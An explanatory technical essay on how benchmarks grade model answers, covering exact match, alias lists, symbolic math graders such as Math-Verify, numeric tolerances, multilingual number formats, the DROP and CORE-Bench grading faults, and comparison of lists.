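Exact match is much less accurate at grading chatbots, which tend to answer in sentences. *Return of EM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared exact-match grades with human grades on Natural Questions, a benchmark of everyday factual questions. The two agreed on 86.9% of answers from an older system that replies in a few words, and on 20.1% of answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat.

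Exact match can also mark correct short answers wrong. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of a model that answered "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" when the reference was "EPA". Across 1,288 answers from eight models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between exact match and human verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

No general rule about capitals or punctuation will turn "EPA" into the agency's full name, but a benchmark can store both and accept either. In *What's in a Name?* (2021), Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber added alternative names from knowledge bases, which are databases of facts about people, places and things, to the reference answers. Exact-match scores rose on all three benchmarks they tried.

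Knowledge bases help with names but do little for dates and quantities. Lee and colleagues had a language model write the alternatives instead. Their program first classified each reference answer by type, such as date, person or sum of money. It then showed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, eight hand-written examples for that type and asked for other acceptable forms, such as "2 hours and 18 minutes" for "138 minutes". Grading uses no language model, and a response passes if it contains any form on the list. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with human ones, averaged over five question-answering systems.

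| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Response equals an original reference | 38.8 | 34.3 |
| Response contains an original reference | 84.1 | 86.8 |
| Contains a reference or a Freebase alias | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| Contains a reference or a model-written form, no examples in the prompt | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Contains a reference or a model-written form, examples matched to answer type | 87.9 | 92.8 |
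| A language model judges each response | 88.1 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from accepting a response that contains the answer, which mainly makes up for the lack of an extraction step. The extra forms add four to six points, but they can also lower accuracy. On Natural Questions, the list written without examples did worse than no list. The good list for Natural Questions cost $1.93 to make, while judging with a language model cost about $0.50 per system, so the list is cheaper once four systems are graded.

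Lee and colleagues then read 50 cases in which their list had made the verdict worse. The list was at fault in 47 of them, and most of these involved dates. For example, the model had added "2017" as an acceptable form of the reference "September 19, 2017", so the grader accepted "September 5, 2017", which contains "2017".

The hand-written examples had encouraged this. One lists "1947" as an acceptable answer to the question of what date India became independent. Another gives Napoleon's height as 168 cm and includes "5.5 inches" among the alternatives. A vague form does less damage if the grader requires the whole answer to equal it. If "2017" were listed, the grader would then accept the answer "2017", which is arguably incomplete, but would reject an answer that gave the wrong day in September 2017.

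### Yes, no and other labels

Even for questions with a fixed set of labels, the grader needs a table that maps each accepted wording to a label, such as "yes", "true", "correct" and "y" to yes. Ho and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their study because exact match works well on them, but the table can be wrong for a particular question. If the question is "Is the claim false?", the reply "False" probably means yes, but the table maps it to no.

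Searching the response for the label is riskier, because the opposite answer may contain it. "Not positive" contains "positive", "incorrect" contains "correct" and "unsafe" contains "safe". Matching only whole words fixes the last two but not the first. Lee and colleagues checked 100 responses to science questions for such errors and found only two that contained the right term and were still wrong, both because they listed several answers. But the correct answers were mostly names of things, and a model seldom names something just to deny it. Denying one of two opposite labels, however, is a normal way of giving the other.

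A safer grader looks up the whole extracted answer in the table and returns "no valid label" if it isn't there. Someone can then read the answers that weren't found and extend the table, preferably before using it to compare models' scores.

### The DROP case

In 2023 Hugging Face added DROP to the Open LLM Leaderboard. DROP's questions require a model to count, sort or calculate with facts from a passage. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. Hugging Face investigated and reported two faults in the grading software in its post *Open LLM Leaderboard*.

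The first was in the order of the normalisation rules. In one example the reference answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", two line breaks, and the start of an invented passage: "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360".

The program first split the response at spaces and certain other separators, but not at line breaks, so the first piece was "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" joined together. It deleted the colon, then rewrote every piece that was a number in a standard form. This turned the reference answer into "10.0" but left the first piece of the response unchanged, because that piece was not a number. Another rule replaced the line breaks with spaces only later, separating "10" from "passage". The program then compared "10.0" with a list of words that contained "10", found no overlap, and gave a correct answer a score of 0.

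Replacing the line breaks first would have let the two tens match, but the F1 score would still have been only 0.25, because the response contained six other words. Those words came from the second fault, which was that the software ended each response at the first full stop. Models that followed the layout of the examples in the prompt gave the answer, started a new line and kept generating a made-up next passage until they produced a full stop. Better models could therefore lose marks for copying the format well. Stopping at a full stop also cut decimals short, so 12.25 became "12". None of the five models that the investigators studied closely got any decimal answers right.

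Hugging Face still had the responses, so it cut each one at the first line break and recomputed the scores. The new scores correlated well with the models' results on other benchmarks, which suggests that the invented passages had caused much of the problem. But regrading could not restore the missing digits. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the response was correct up to the full stop that ended it. Of the remaining responses, 40% ended in a number that the software might have cut short.

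Hugging Face estimated that it would have to run the models again on more than half of the examples, at great expense. It also had no correct grader, because the leaderboard's code followed DROP's official code, which was itself flawed. It removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version.

### Where string rules run out

Better rules in a better order would have fixed the normalisation fault in DROP and many failures in mathematics. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based grader rejected, including "f(x)=2x" for "f(x) = 2 x" and an interval that ended in ∞ where the reference had +∞. A rule that deletes spaces would fix the first, and a rule that deletes a plus sign before ∞ would fix the second.

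The answers 2√2 and √8 are harder to match because they are equal but their spelling doesn't show it. A programmer could write a rule that moves square factors out of a root, but 1/√2 and √2/2 would need a different rule, and (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 would need another. Continuing to add such rules gradually amounts to writing a computer algebra system.

Xin measured the difference by rewriting 404 square-root answers in equivalent forms and passing them to several graders. A string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project rejected 35.1% of them, while Math-Verify, which uses algebra, rejected one (0.2%).

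### From text to algebra

A symbolic grader turns each answer into a mathematical object and compares the objects. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* first extracts an answer from the text, which is usually written in the typesetting language LaTeX. It then parses the answer into an object in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and compares that object with one built from the reference answer.

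A SymPy object is a tree. The tree for 2√2 is a product with two branches, the number 2 and the square root of 2. SymPy simplifies square roots of whole numbers as it builds them, so √8 gives exactly the same tree and the comparison is trivial. The trees for x(x + 1) and x² + x remain different. For such cases Math-Verify has a series of tests, and it tries the cheap ones first:

- It compares the normalised strings.
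- It compares the trees, treating a + b and b + a as the same.
- If both answers are numbers, it compares their values to a set precision.
- It subtracts one expression from the other and asks SymPy to simplify the difference. If the result is zero, the answers are equal.

The library has further tests for inequalities, intervals, sets and matrices.

Simplification can't always show whether two answers are equal. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide, for every expression in a fairly small family that includes sines, exponentials and absolute values, whether it equals zero. So two answers may be equal even if SymPy fails to reduce their difference to zero.

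Another method is to substitute numbers for the variables. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that checks a model's algebra while the model is still writing. Using a procedure from the ASyMOB benchmark's grader, the program substitutes the same sampled values into both sides of an equation and compares the results. This is faster and works on some expressions that SymPy can't simplify, but expressions that aren't equivalent can still give the same results. For example, √(x²) and x would match if all the sampled values were positive, although they differ when x is negative.

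A symbolic grader can also accept an answer that equals the reference but doesn't do what the task asked. If the task is to expand (x + 1)², a model that repeats "(x + 1)²" is marked correct because the two expressions are equal. Math-Verify guards against one version of this. When the reference answer is the interval (1, 2), it rejects "1 < x < 2", because a model asked to solve an inequality might otherwise earn credit by copying the inequality from the question. It accepts the interval when the reference is the inequality, so swapping the reference and the model's answer in the code changes some verdicts.

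### Regrading 3,751 models

The regrading of the Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025 shows how much the quality of a symbolic grader can matter. The test consisted of 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. The old grader already used SymPy, so the change was from a poor symbolic grader to a better one. Besides the extraction failures, Hugging Face lists failures of parsing and comparison.

| Step | Answer, or pair of answers | Old grader | Math-Verify |
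|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | reads 0 | reads the equation |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | reads nothing | reads two intervals |
| Parsing | a matrix of fractions | reads nothing | reads the matrix |
| Comparison | 7√(1/2) and 7√0.5 | different | equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} | different | equal |

On average, a model was credited with 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and a few models gained almost 90 points in those subjects. Hugging Face thinks this is because answers in those subjects are often sets or matrices.

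Some model families gained far more than others. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top places in the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose 200 places or more.

Better algebra explains only part of this. The DeepSeek models' gain came mostly from extraction, because they usually put their answers in a box and the old grader could not extract them. Zhou's results in the previous section also showed that extraction mattered more than comparison.

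Higher scores do not prove that the new grader is more accurate, because accepting wrong answers would also raise them. Hugging Face does not report having people check the verdicts that changed. Still, the answers in its examples are plainly correct, and the Qwen models had been scoring well below the results their developers published, so most of the gain is probably real.

The library's documentation has the same weakness. It claims that Math-Verify is the most accurate of three graders because it gave the highest score on MATH, 0.1328, compared with 0.1288 from the Qwen team's grader and 0.0802 from the one in a standard evaluation package. The Qwen grader, an older parser, probably already captured most of the benefit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) likewise describes the Qwen and Hugging Face graders as generally comparable, unlike a simpler grader that mostly matches strings.

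### What parsing gets wrong

A string comparison uses every character that normalisation leaves in place, but a parser can read part of an answer, drop the rest and still return a valid object. In *Some wrong cases*, a report on Math-Verify's public issue tracker, xiaobanni (2025) tested 18 pairs of answers and judged nine of the verdicts wrong. Math-Verify accepted 1 when the reference was 1√19, apparently because it read only the first character of the reference.

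The main cause was that Math-Verify looks for most LaTeX only between markers such as dollar signs, and the answers had none. Rewriting the pairs, mostly by adding dollar signs, corrected seven of the nine verdicts. It also exposed a different bug, in which the parser read the mixed number 2½ as 2 × ½, so the grader accepted 1 as equal to 2½. The maintainer fixed this bug soon afterwards.

Other parsers have had similar faults. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader from Qwen, tested while choosing one for training, that lost the exponent when it parsed a². A grader that did this to both the response and the reference answer could not tell a² from a³. The report also found that parsing the reference answer directly could change it, and that putting it in a box first avoided this. An error in the reference answer is worse than a misread response because it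 affects the grading of every response to the question.

Symbolic comparison fails more often on longer formulas. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, built a benchmark of university-level problems whose answers are objects such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They report that SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in, and they attribute this to both the order of the letters and the typesetting of the i, which was upright in one answer and italic in the other. The typesetting seems the more likely cause, since SymPy ignores the order of factors once it has parsed them. If the parser reads one i as the imaginary unit and the other as an ordinary variable, simplifying the expressions won't make them equal. In another case, the grader rejected an infinite product because the model had used m as the index and the reference had used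 n.

Aggarwal and colleagues also collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify disagreed with a judge model, OpenAI's o3. Math-Verify had accepted half of them and o3 had accepted the other half. Two people labelled each answer and agreed on 168, of which 75 were equivalent to the reference and 93 were not. The judge was right on 94.05% of the 168, and Math-Verify was right on the remaining 10. Math-Verify had therefore accepted at least 83 wrong answers and rejected at least 65 correct ones.

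The sample contains only disagreements and was deliberately balanced between the two kinds, so these figures are not error rates. They do show that false positives are a problem for symbolic graders on complicated answers, even though rule-based graders have high precision on the simpler answers that most studies use.

Sometimes a parser returns nothing, or the algebra takes too long. Xin tested a simple grader that tried an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then SymPy. It accepted every equivalent answer on which it reached a verdict, but it reached none on 12.7% of them, including all 634 that were sets. (Math-Verify always returned a verdict, and most of its wrong rejections came from stray spaces and punctuation.)

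Long computations need a time limit, and Math-Verify has one. A simplification that finishes just in time on a fast machine may run out of time on a slow or busy one. This weakens one of the main arguments for fixed rules, that they give the same grade on any computer.

Verdicts can also depend on the software version. The package index piwheels lists 17 releases of *math-verify* between January 2025 and January 2026, and some of them changed verdicts. The release notes for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* describe a bug that merged separate boxes, so that a model which boxed 1 and then revised its answer to a boxed 2 was treated as having answered "1, 2". A later release fixed the reading of decimals written with a comma, such as 0,5. Another added an option to report internal errors, which can help a researcher distinguish a crash from a rejection.

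The documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, includes a grader for MATH problems that compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise it strips the spaces from the ends of both answers and compares them as strings, so the same training code would reward √8 when the correct answer is 2√2 on one machine and not on another.

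## Comparing numbers within a tolerance

A grader that compares numbers by value accepts .5 and 0.50 when the correct answer is 0.5. But it first has to find the right number in the text, and someone has to decide how far apart two numbers can be and still count as the same answer.

### Turning text into a number

Most graders use Python, whose `float()` function converts a string into a number. It reads "0.5" and "5e-1", but raises an error on "12,000", "60%" or "0.5 cm". Programmers therefore clean the string first, but each cleaning rule can turn some other answer into the wrong number.

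| Answer | Usual cleaning rule | Result | What the rule can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | delete commas | 12000 | "0,5", a decimal in many languages, becomes 5 |
| $5 | delete currency symbols | 5 | "€5" also becomes 5 |
| 0.5 cm | delete units | 0.5 | "0.5 m" also becomes 0.5 |
| 60% | delete the sign, and perhaps divide by 100 | 60 or 0.6 | the reference may use the other form |
| 3 × 10^8 | rewrite as 3e8 | 300000000 | "3.10^8", another way to write it, doesn't fit the pattern |

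*inspect_ai.scorer*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing library, describes a numeric comparison that removes $, € and £, thousands commas, and bold and italic markers. The comparison keeps percent signs because "60%" is ambiguous.

Units cause a similar problem. If the snail moves 0.5 cm per minute, a grader that deletes both "cm" and "m" accepts "0.5 m", which is a hundred times too far. A grader that deletes only the unit named in the question avoids this error but rejects the correct answer "5 mm". To handle both cases, the grader needs a table of conversion factors.

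### Separators in other languages

A French response may write two thousand as "2.000" or "2 000", and eighteen euros as "18,00 €". In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such formatting differences affect scores by testing 11 models on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages.

The first grader was a short function from Kaggle, a website that hosts benchmarks. The function looks for the word "Answer", or its equivalent in the language of the question, and deletes every comma after it. It then takes the last number and removes any zeros at the end of a decimal. It reads "2.000" as a decimal and returns 2. It turns "2 000" into "000" and "18,00" into 1800.

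Peter and colleagues wrote a replacement function that takes the last number anywhere in the response. If that number ends in a comma or full stop and two zeros, the function drops these characters, treating them as the cents of a price. Peter and colleagues also corrected many translation errors in the questions, and they report the effect of each change separately.

| Model and language | Original questions, Kaggle function | Original questions, new function | Corrected questions, Kaggle function | Corrected questions, new function |
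|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spanish | 88.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |

With the original questions and function, GPT-5 seemed to be 17.6 points worse at arithmetic in French than in English. The new function alone reduced the gap by 10 points, and correcting the questions as well reduced it to 1.2 points, or three questions. When Zhang and colleagues compared old and new English problems, most of the grading error cancelled out because it affected both sets. Here the error almost entirely affected languages other than English, so it looked like a difference in ability.

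The Bengali result has another cause. Gemma often wrote its answer in Bengali numerals, such as ১৮ for 18, and the Kaggle function returns text, so ১৮ and 18 are different strings. Peter and colleagues fixed this by converting each Bengali digit to the matching digit from 0 to 9. Python's `float()` reads Bengali digits correctly, so comparing values instead of text would probably have worked too.

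Peter and colleagues name German as another language at risk, because it also uses a full stop to separate thousands. But the new function didn't change the German score of any of the 11 models, perhaps because they wrote German numbers without separators. The gains from correcting the questions should be treated with some caution, because Peter and colleagues looked for translation errors mainly in questions that most strong models failed, and revised them until models could solve them, which would tend to raise scores. This problem doesn't apply to the effect of the grading function.

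The new function works on MGSM because every answer there is a whole number, and Peter and colleagues warn against using it elsewhere without revision. A program cannot always determine a number from its characters alone. For example, "1.234" means 1.234 in English but 1,234 in German, so the grader also has to take the language of the response into account.

### The formulas and the errors they produce

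Let x be the model's number and r the reference answer. The usual tests are:

- **Absolute tolerance:** |x − r| ≤ a
- **Relative tolerance:** |x − r| ≤ p × |r|
- **Combined tolerance:** |x − r| ≤ a + p × |r|, or |x − r| ≤ the larger of a and p × |r|
- **Rounding to d decimal places:** round(x, d) = round(r, d)

Libraries combine the two tolerances differently. Python's `math.isclose` multiplies p by the larger of the absolute values of x and r, then uses the larger of the two tolerances. NumPy's `isclose` multiplies p by the absolute value of its second argument, then adds the two tolerances, so swapping the response and the reference can change the result.

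A hand-written formula can accept "infinity" as a match for any reference answer. `float()` converts the word to an infinite value. If the program then multiplies p by the larger of the two numbers, both sides of the test become infinite and the test passes. `math.isclose` has a rule to prevent this.

The table shows which answers three tolerances accept.

| Reference answer | Absolute, 0.01 | Relative, 10⁻⁴ | Relative, 5% |
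|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 to 0.01 | only 0 | only 0 |
| 0.003 | −0.007 to 0.013 | 0.0029997 to 0.0030003 | 0.00285 to 0.00315 |
| 7 | 6.99 to 7.01 | 6.9993 to 7.0007 | 6.65 to 7.35 |
| 2,000 | 1,999.99 to 2,000.01 | 1,999.8 to 2,000.2 | 1,900 to 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 9,999.99 to 10,000.01 | 9,999 to 10,001 | 9,500 to 10,500 |

An absolute tolerance suits numbers of similar size. If the reference answer is 0.003, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts 0, 0.012 (four times the right value) and some negative numbers.

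A relative tolerance scales with the size of the number, which is a disadvantage when the answer is a count. With a relative tolerance of p, the grader starts to accept counts that are off by one when the reference reaches about 1/p. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ that is 10,000, which explains why the grader in Xin's audit accepted 10,001. For 5% it is 20, so 21 passes for 20. Below the threshold, the grader correctly rejects a count that is off by one, so whether a model loses the mark for this mistake depends on how large the numbers in the problem are.

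When the correct answer is zero, a relative tolerance allows no error, because any fraction of zero is zero. A model that uses Python to calculate the sine of π gets about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of exactly 0, and every purely relative test rejects it. Adding a small absolute tolerance solves this but creates a problem for very small quantities. NumPy's default absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁸, so if the correct answer is the charge of an electron, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, the test accepts 0 and any other number smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻⁸.

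The 5% tolerance is common in benchmarks of questions about charts. Nobody can read the height of an unlabelled bar exactly, so ChartQA, a widely used benchmark, accepts any number within 5% of the reference. It took this rule from the earlier PlotQA. But the answer to a chart question may be a year. If the reference is 2000, every year from 1900 to 2100 passes, which is probably every year on the chart. The later ChartQAPro labels answers that are years and requires them to match exactly.

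If a grader rounds both numbers instead of using a tolerance, it can accept one difference and reject a much smaller one. To two decimal places, 0.1151 and 0.1249 both round to 0.12 and match, although they differ by almost 0.01. But 0.1249 and 0.1251 round to 0.12 and 0.13, so they don't match, although they differ by only 0.0002. Python also rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, so 0.125 becomes 0.12. A model that correctly answers 0.125 then fails if the person who wrote the reference answer rounded it to 0.13.

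### What `math_equal` accepts

The evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from Alibaba, includes a function called `math_equal` that many projects have copied or adapted. AgentScope's `trinity.common.rewards.qwen25_eval` module is a simplified version of that code for training, and VLMEvalKit's `grader.py` contains a version of `math_equal` with an adjustable tolerance.

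If both answers are numbers, `math_equal` by default compares the response with the reference, the reference divided by 100, and the reference multiplied by 100. It accepts a match with any of the three, usually within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. If the programmer turns off the `include_percentage` option, it compares the response only with the reference itself.

The option is useful when a question asks for a percentage. If the reference answer is 25 and the model writes "25%", the function converts the model's answer to 0.25, which matches the reference only after the reference is divided by 100.

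However, the function applies this rule to every numeric question, even those that don't involve percentages. For the snail question, where the reference is 0.5, it also accepts 0.005 and 50. Metres and centimetres differ by a factor of 100, as do dollars and cents, so the function accepts answers with a common unit-conversion mistake. It can also accept wrong percentages. If the reference is "50%" and the model answers "0.5%", the function converts them to 0.5 and 0.005 and accepts the answer.

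On most other questions the option probably does little harm, because a wrong answer is rarely off by a factor of exactly 100. It would still be better if the program tried the other two values only when one of the answers contains a percent sign or the question asks for a percentage.

The copies also show that programmers noticed the problem with large numbers. In the version in the AI developer inclusionAI's training code, a programmer warns in a comment that the relative tolerance significantly affects results on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. A disabled rule next to the comment is stricter for large numbers. If the reference was a whole number, it would round the response to the nearest whole number before comparing them. It would reject 10,001 for 10,000, but it would accept 7.4 for 7, which the active rule rejects.

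Adapting the function can add new errors. One version rounds every answer below 1 to two significant digits and accepts the response if the results match. The programmer presumably had small decimals in mind, but negative numbers are also below 1, so this version accepts −1234 when the reference is −1200. It also evaluates fractions by running the answer as Python code. Python uses ^ for bitwise XOR, not exponentiation, so 10^3 equals 9 and this version accepts "10^3" when the correct answer is 9.

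### CORE-Bench and the interval that shrank to nothing

The correct answer to some questions varies. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent (a model that can run programs and work through many steps) can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The agent must report results such as the accuracy of a trained model, which can differ between two correct runs if the code uses random numbers.

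Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, dealt with this by running the code for each paper three times themselves. They accept an agent's number if it falls within a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated to contain the result of one more run 95% of the time. The interval is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, m is their mean and s is their sample standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The 1 under the root allows for the variation of the new run, and the 1/n allows for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when n is small, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the variation. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up from the same group, print a function that calculates this interval.

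For three runs, t is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends 4.97 sample standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the three runs gave accuracies of 80, 81 and 82, the mean would be 81 and the standard deviation 1, and the grader would accept anything from 76.03 to 85.97. That range is wide enough to let some wrong answers through. The interval would extend 3.04 standard deviations on either side with five runs, and 2.37 with ten.

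The formula fails when all three runs give the same number. The standard deviation is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and the grader has no tolerance. This must have been the usual case, because only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run. Anthropic gives an example in which the expected answer was "96.124991…" and the grader rejected "96.12". An agent solves a CORE-Bench task only if it answers every question correctly, so one such rejection could make it fail the whole task.

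Three identical results also don't prove that a computation always gives the same answer. If a program gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, three runs will all give the more common answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Nadgir and colleagues found this problem in a question that asked for the label of a line on a plot. Their three original runs had agreed, but several agents that seemed to have made no mistakes got a different answer, and two more runs showed that the result varied. For another question, the answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.6 or Python 3.12 with newer libraries, which repeated runs on one computer would not have revealed.

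### How much of the CORE-Bench rise came from grading

Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench after fixes to the grading and a change of scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. The increase therefore doesn't measure the effect of strict grading alone. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists the score after one change but before the other.

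| Scaffold and grading | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42.22% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, original grading | 77.78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, after manual checks | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

The new scaffold therefore accounts for about 36 points and the grading changes for about 18. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers say they regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Removing that task alone would have raised the score only to 79.5% (35 of 44), so regrading produced nearly all of the 18 points. The counts imply a net gain of seven solved tasks rather than eight, and the post doesn't explain the difference.

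The tolerance caused the problem in only some of those tasks. In others, the agent interpreted an unclear question in a reasonable way that the grader didn't accept. Nadgir and colleagues later found 15 faulty tasks among the original 45. They classified seven as grading errors, including rounding and floating-point differences and questions with more than one right answer. Four tasks were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong reference answer.

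These errors went unnoticed for more than a year because an overly strict tolerance only lowers the scores of agents that reach the right number. When the benchmark was new, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks, and many attempts failed before producing a number. As agents improved, a growing share of the remaining failures came from grading errors.

Two attempts to fix the tolerance can still reject a correct answer that is rounded when the reference is not. Nadgir and colleagues widened each interval by NumPy's default tolerances and also decided to accept an unrounded number when the reference is rounded. Neither change covers Anthropic's example, where the rounded response, 96.12, differs from the unrounded reference by about 0.005, five times what NumPy's defaults allow. Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a separate version of the benchmark, began rounding the agent's answer to the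 precision of the reference in December 2025. This doesn't cover the example either, because rounding 96.12 to six decimal places leaves it unchanged.

### Choosing a tolerance from the question

A good tolerance is larger than the differences between correct answers and smaller than the distance to the nearest likely mistake. Both limits depend on the question, so a single tolerance for a whole benchmark will often be wrong for some of its questions.

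Counts, years and other whole numbers have one correct value, so the tolerance should be zero. GAIA allows no tolerance for any number. The program should still convert both answers to numbers first, so that "24.0" matches 24.

Measurements and physical calculations need a fairly loose tolerance. In a mechanics problem, one solver may take the acceleration due to gravity as 9.8 m/s² and another as 9.81 m/s², a difference of 0.1%. If the answer is proportional to that value, a relative tolerance of 0.01% would reject one solver's answer, while 1% would accept both. But 1% is too loose for many financial questions. If a bank pays 5% a year on $1,000 and compounds the interest monthly, the balance after a year is $1,051.16. Without compounding it is $1,050.00, which is only 0.11% lower. A 1% tolerance would therefore accept an answer that ignored compounding, even though the question may have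 been testing that.

If the model has to round a result, the question should state the number of decimal places, d. The grader can then accept any answer within ½ × 10⁻ᵈ of the unrounded reference, which is half a unit in the last place. If CORE-Bench had asked for two places, this rule would have accepted 96.12, which is within 0.005 of 96.124991. The grader shouldn't infer d from the response, because an answer of "100" could then pass as rounded to the nearest hundred. The alternative is to forbid rounding, as Nadgir and colleagues did in a later study where people and agents reproduced results from 20 papers.

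Noisy computations need a tolerance based on repeated runs, with a minimum for cases where the runs happen to agree. A simple version accepts an answer if it differs from the mean by no more than the prediction interval's half-width or the rounding allowance, whichever is larger. The study of 20 papers applied the two tests in sequence. Participants first rounded their result to the same number of decimal places as the paper's value and checked whether it matched that value to within about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. They ran the code twice more and calculated the interval only if it didn't match.

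The instructions for that second step mistakenly tell participants to check whether the reproduced value falls within the interval, which the function calculates from the reproduced values themselves. With three values, this check always passes, because the interval extends 4.97 sample standard deviations either side of the mean and none of the values can be more than 1.155 standard deviations from it. The instructions should have participants check the paper's value instead.

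## Comparing lists and dictionaries element by element

Many answers have several parts, such as all the solutions of an equation, or the supplier, date and total of an invoice. To grade them, the grader has to compare two lists or two dictionaries (collections of named values, such as `{"speed": 0.5, "unit": "cm/min"}`). It usually compares one pair of elements at a time, as text or as numbers, and combines the results. A programmer first has to decide how to split the text into elements, which elements to compare with each other, and how to handle missing, extra or repeated elements.

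### Splitting the text

Splitting at commas works for "2, 3, 5", but it also splits "Washington, D.C." in two, 12,000 into 12 and 000, and the points (6, 3) and (9, 3) into four fragments. GAIA's grader splits at semicolons as well as commas. Splitting at "and" would turn "Trinidad and Tobago" into two elements. Applying the same rule to the model's answer and the reference answer does not prevent mismatches, because 12000 is one element and 12,000 is two.

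Formats such as JSON use quotation marks and brackets to show where each element ends, so the grader doesn't have to guess, but a response can then fail because it doesn't parse. *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark that includes extraction from documents, gives no points for invalid JSON. *AgenticIE* (2025), which extracts data from regulatory documents, first cleans up stray code markers and malformed braces. The grader in *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a set of Korean web-search tasks, tries to parse the response as JSON, then as a table, then as comma-separated values. If all three fail, it searches the free text, but the response can then earn credit only for recall.

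### Order and repeats

Two ordered lists match if they have the same elements in the same positions. Two multisets match if they have the same elements the same number of times, in any order. Two sets match if they have the same distinct elements, however often each appears. Suppose the question asks for the roots of (x − 2)²(x − 3) = 0 and the reference answer is "2, 2, 3". The answer "3, 2, 2" matches as a multiset or a set but not as an ordered list, and "2, 3" matches only as a set.

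| Response | As ordered lists | As multisets | As sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 3, 2, 2 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 2, 3, 3 | rejects | rejects | accepts |

For a polynomial with roots 2, 2 and 3, the answer "2, 3" is correct if the question asks for distinct roots, but incomplete if the double root must be listed twice. The answer "2, 3, 3" repeats the wrong root, but a set comparison accepts it.

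Mathematics graders can reject a correct answer because its elements are in a different order from the reference. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several graders on 750 responses to problems from a set built to be hard to grade. Math-Verify accepted only 38.6% of the correct answers, and they describe it as brittle when orderings differ. In one example, the reference listed the numbers 10 to 14 and then −2 to 2. Math-Verify rejected a response that gave the same ten numbers in two boxes with the lower group first. It also rejected a pair of four-number lists in swapped order. It accepted four points in four separate boxes when they followed the reference's order, so the rejections were probably due to the order rather than the boxes. A wrapper for Math-Verify in the training library verl accepted all three answers. Across the whole sample, the wrapper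 accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and no wrong ones.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compares values by an address that includes their position, such as `items.0.name`, so a correct value in the wrong place scores zero. This rule is intended for receipt lines, speaker turns and timelines, where order is part of the answer. *VAREX* (2026), which tests extraction from documents, ignores order so that a model doesn't lose marks for reading the rows of a table in a different sequence.

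Comparing by position may penalize an omission more than users want. If a model leaves out the first of five items, every later item moves up one place and the model scores zero. One missing line had a similar effect in the linguistics puzzles of the IOL-AI Challenge. Other measures separate omissions from reordering. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Pairwise order accuracy is the share of pairs in the right relative order, counting only items that both lists contain. F1 ignores order, and for lists it equals twice the number of matched items divided by the total number of items in both lists. The table applies all of these measures to the reference list A, B, C, D, E.

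| Response | Items in the right position | Edit distance | Pairs in the right order | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | 0 of 5 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 89% |
| B, C, D, E, A | 0 of 5 | 2 | 6 of 10 | 100% |
| E, B, C, D, A | 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 of 10 | 100% |
| A, B | 2 of 5 | 3 | 1 of 1 | 57% |

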